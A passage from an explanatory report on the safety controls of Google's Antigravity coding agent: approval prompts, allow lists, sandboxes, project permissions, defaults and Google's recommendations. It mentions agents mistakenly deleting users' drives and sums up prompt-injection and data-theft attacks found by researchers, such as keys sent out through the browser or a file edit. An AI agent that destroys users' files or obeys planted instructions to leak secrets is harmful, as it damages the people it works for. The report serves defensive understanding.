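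CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in April 2026 that let attackers run code even in strict mode. Google had already fixed it on 28 February and paid a bounty.

### What each protection can stop

An accidental deletion and a leaked password make good tests, because a protection that handles one may do nothing about the other.

Human approval stops a deletion if the request names the wrong folder and the user notices. It probably wouldn't have saved the Cursor user's C drive, because the path in that command looked right. Theft can be harder to spot, because a web address containing a key looks much like any other long address.

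An allow list doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it protects users only if its entries are safe. If "rmdir" isn't on the list, the agent has to ask before using it. But if a user allows every command that starts with "python" to save time when running tests, the agent can run a Python program that accidentally deletes folders or sends stolen files over the internet. Lists of permitted websites have the same weakness, as PromptArmor showed with the logging site on Google's starter list.

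According to xAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, permissions control whether a tool call runs, while the sandbox limits what an approved call can do. If a sandbox allows changes only inside the project, a delete command mistakenly aimed at the root of the D drive could still erase the project, but not files outside it, such as family photos.

Whether the sandbox also stops theft depends on its settings. xAI's profile for normal development lets commands write only to the project and a few other folders, but they can read any file and use the network. These limits would stop a command from wiping a drive but not from stealing a password. The profile for untrusted projects blocks network access, so a command could still read a key in the project folder but couldn't send it anywhere. Antigravity's strict mode also blocks network access, so commands that download software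 packages fail.

Some of an agent's tools may also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that the sandbox in its own agent, Claude Code, covers shell commands but not file tools or MCP servers. Antigravity's sandbox was also built for terminal commands. Mindgard's attack worked through a file edit, and PromptArmor's demonstration sent the keys out through the browser, so a sandbox around the terminal alone would have stopped neither.

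None of these changes would have helped the physician whose secret key ended up in an app's public code, unless someone had read the code before publishing it.

### From one editor to several products

On 19 May 2026, at its I/O conference, Google released Antigravity 2.0, a desktop app for starting and monitoring agents. It grew out of the Agent Manager but has no code editor. Google also released a command-line tool for running the agent in a terminal and a software development kit (SDK), a Python library for building custom agents. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, the command-line tool replaced Google's older Gemini CLI, which stopped serving individual users on 18 June.

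The original editor became a separate product, the Antigravity IDE. Google's tutorial still recommends it for developers, but *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes the app as the version getting most of Google's effort. The guide, updated on 1 December, covers version 2.35.1 of the app. The IDE had reached only 2.6.0 by late October.

On 20 August Google added extensions that put the agent inside other companies' editors, including Visual Studio Code, JetBrains, Zed and Apple's Xcode. Google's *Introducing IDE Extensions* compares the editor to a debugger, which a programmer opens to examine a particular problem closely. Google expects more work to happen in the app or the command-line tool, where people direct agents instead of typing code.

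Subscribers to the AI Pro plan started getting Gemini 4 Argon on 15 October, according to Schoon (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*. By November, business customers could choose from three Gemini 4 models, as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 if an administrator allowed it. Version 2.29 added a voice mode and agents that run in the cloud, according to HelenTech's *Google Antigravity 2.29 が公開。クラウドで動くリモートエージェントと音声モードを追加*. Varun Mohan, the former Windsurf chief, was still leading Antigravity when Google published an interview with him on 30 November (Schneider, 2026, *How agents are reshaping software engineering*).

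Google now also aims the app at people who don't write code. On first launch, it asks what kind of work the user does. Copes found that answers such as Science or Design lead to a layout that hides the terminal, the code changes and Git. The agent is the same in this layout. Tassos was a graphic designer, so if he had picked Design, he would have started with fewer ways to check the agent's work than he had in 2025. Users can switch layouts at any time, but a beginner may not know why they would want to.

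### The Windows sandbox and tighter rules

NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.7*, a copy of Google's release notes, shows that the command-line tool had a Windows sandbox by 10 June 2026, because that version fixed network faults in it. Later forum posts describe new problems with a sandbox in the Windows IDE. One user reported that it left stray permissions on files, after which other programs such as Discord wouldn't start. Another said every command failed before it began because the sandbox couldn't open a basic Windows device. These are individual complaints, but they suggest the Windows sandbox was still unreliable for some people.

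Google also tightened the rules for commands. In November 2025, an allow-list entry on macOS or Linux only had to match the start of a command. According to the changelog that Fedora Copr packages with the command-line tool, PowerShell scripts, complex redirections and anything the tool can't parse now have to match an entry exactly. This makes it harder to hide a harmful command behind an approved one, but it also leads to more prompts when a command changes slightly.

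Google also added .git, the folder that holds a project's history, to the paths the sandbox protects, according to the same changelog. This fills a gap in the deletion test, because a sandbox that lets the agent edit a project normally lets it delete the project too. If the history survives, the user can restore whatever they had saved to it, which would help with losses like the one David_Alves reported, provided that the sandbox is on.

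Google also fixed a bug in which the sandbox did not log a blocked network request if the command that made it otherwise finished normally, according to NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.10*. The sandbox still blocked the request, but a user could have missed the only sign that something had tried to send data out.

Users can also make the command-line tool request permission before it reads or edits particular files. In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, a user of version 1.1.1 lists settings that do this for .env and .git-credentials, which often hold passwords and keys. Such a rule helps prevent theft because it applies even inside a folder the agent can otherwise use freely. But as PromptArmor's demonstration showed, it gives little protection unless it covers every tool that can read the file.

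### Supervising several agents

Antigravity 2.0 organises work into projects, which can each contain several folders, such as the code for a website and its server. A project starts with the user's general permissions, which the user can then change for that project alone. These include which files and web addresses the agent can reach, which MCP tools it can use and whether it needs approval to run commands.

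This makes Meta's Agents Rule of Two much easier to follow. A developer could keep one project for reading strangers' code, with no passwords in it, and another for the company's private code, with no browser and no outside tools. Neither agent would have everything it needs for the theft that PromptArmor demonstrated. But users have to set up the projects this way and remember which one they are in. An agent can also damage more by mistake in a project with more folders.

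Running agents in parallel makes approval harder. If one agent asks for permission ten times an hour, a developer can probably read each request and remember what the agent was doing. Five agents would make fifty requests an hour from five different tasks, and the developer would have to recall the right task each time or approve without really checking. A sandbox avoids this problem because it applies the same limits to every command.

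Each agent can also do more between user messages. Version 1.0.7 of the command-line tool raised the limit for Gemini models to 512 tool calls in a single turn. Users can also schedule tasks, for example every Monday at 9 a.m., when there may be nobody at the computer to approve anything. A scheduled agent that needs approval has to wait, which tempts users to let it proceed without asking.

Google's own tutorial tells readers that the agent may request permissions while it builds a small news program, "so please allow that". It also says that a warning may appear when they open the IDE, calls this normal and tells them to click Yes. That's fine for a harmless exercise, but it teaches new users to treat approval as a formality.

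A Windows user complained on Google's forum that Antigravity 2.0 required constant approvals, often with no option to allow an action permanently, while the IDE had a sandboxed setting that required far fewer. The user didn't object to the sandbox. Wanting fewer approvals inside a sandbox is reasonable, because a working sandbox lets people approve fewer actions without risking the whole computer.

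### Current defaults and Google's advice

Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, which covers business customers, describes the current defaults most clearly. It also recommends settings in a passage about using other companies' models.

| Setting | Default for businesses, November 2026 | Google's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | Always proceed | Require review, or Proceed in sandbox |
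| Sandbox mode | Disabled | On for untrusted code, dependencies or web content |
| Files outside the project | Deny | Keep on Deny |
| Browser access | Disabled | On, limited to a list of addresses |
| JavaScript in the browser | Disabled | None given |
| MCP servers | Disabled | None given |

As the first two rows show, commands run by default without a prompt or a sandbox. This is looser than the launch setting, which let the agent decide when to ask. Google recommends against this default. It says both of its recommended settings make developers approve commands before they run, but one of them, Proceed in sandbox, runs commands automatically.

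The other defaults are stricter, and denying access to outside files should in principle prevent another drive from being erased. But the rule may not cover terminal commands, a gap that Zhong and colleagues found in other coding agents. If it doesn't, nothing else in the default setup would stop a mistaken delete command.

For browser access and MCP servers, "Disabled" could mean either that agents have no access or that no controls apply, because Google describes both settings as ways to control access. For MCP, it more likely means that agents have no access, since Google notes that some editors need MCP turned on to work with Antigravity.

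These defaults may not apply to personal accounts. The tutorial and the complaint about constant approvals suggest that the personal app requires approval for at least some actions, but they don't show which ones, or whether the sandbox is on by default.

Google is more cautious with agents that run on its own servers. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, hosted agents start in a sandbox with no access to outside networks, and the customer has to list the sites they can reach. Google also offers the Antigravity agent this way, and its *Environments in managed agents* shows how a developer can start the agent in a fresh remote sandbox. An agent there has no access to the developer's drives, so a bad delete command can destroy only what is in the sandbox or connected to it. The strict default is easier to choose in the cloud because a hosted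 agent starts with an empty machine, while a desktop agent has to work with the tools and files already there.

### MCP tools, the November flaws and prompt injection

Rehberger had complained that users couldn't keep a dangerous MCP tool switched on and approve each use. Users can now choose which tools each project gets, and administrators can limit a company to approved servers. These controls reduce the number of tools an attacker could misuse, but they don't provide the per-use approval Rehberger asked for. In the tutorial's example, a user asks the agent to put a service online, and the agent finds and uses the right MCP server. The tutorial mentions no approval step, so it is unclear whether Antigravity now requests approval before such calls.

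Copes notes that the app also offers to import a user's MCP servers and rules from rival tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. A server that was safe under one tool's permissions may not be safe under another's. Google warns businesses that Android Studio and JetBrains editors can add their own MCP tools, which the administrator's limits don't reliably cover.

It's also unclear how many of the November flaws Google fixed, including those on its known-issues list. Google has since added protections that would make some of those attacks harder, but it doesn't appear to have published which flaws each change fixed. An answer would matter most for the flaw Mindgard reported, because only a reliably enforced file rule would stop it.

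Prompt injection remains unsolved, and the problem isn't limited to Gemini. Google Cloud warns its business customers that other companies' models are vulnerable too. It cites the model maker's safety training as one protection, but still advises customers to restrict websites and use a sandbox for untrusted material. This suggests that none of the models on offer can be trusted to ignore a planted instruction.
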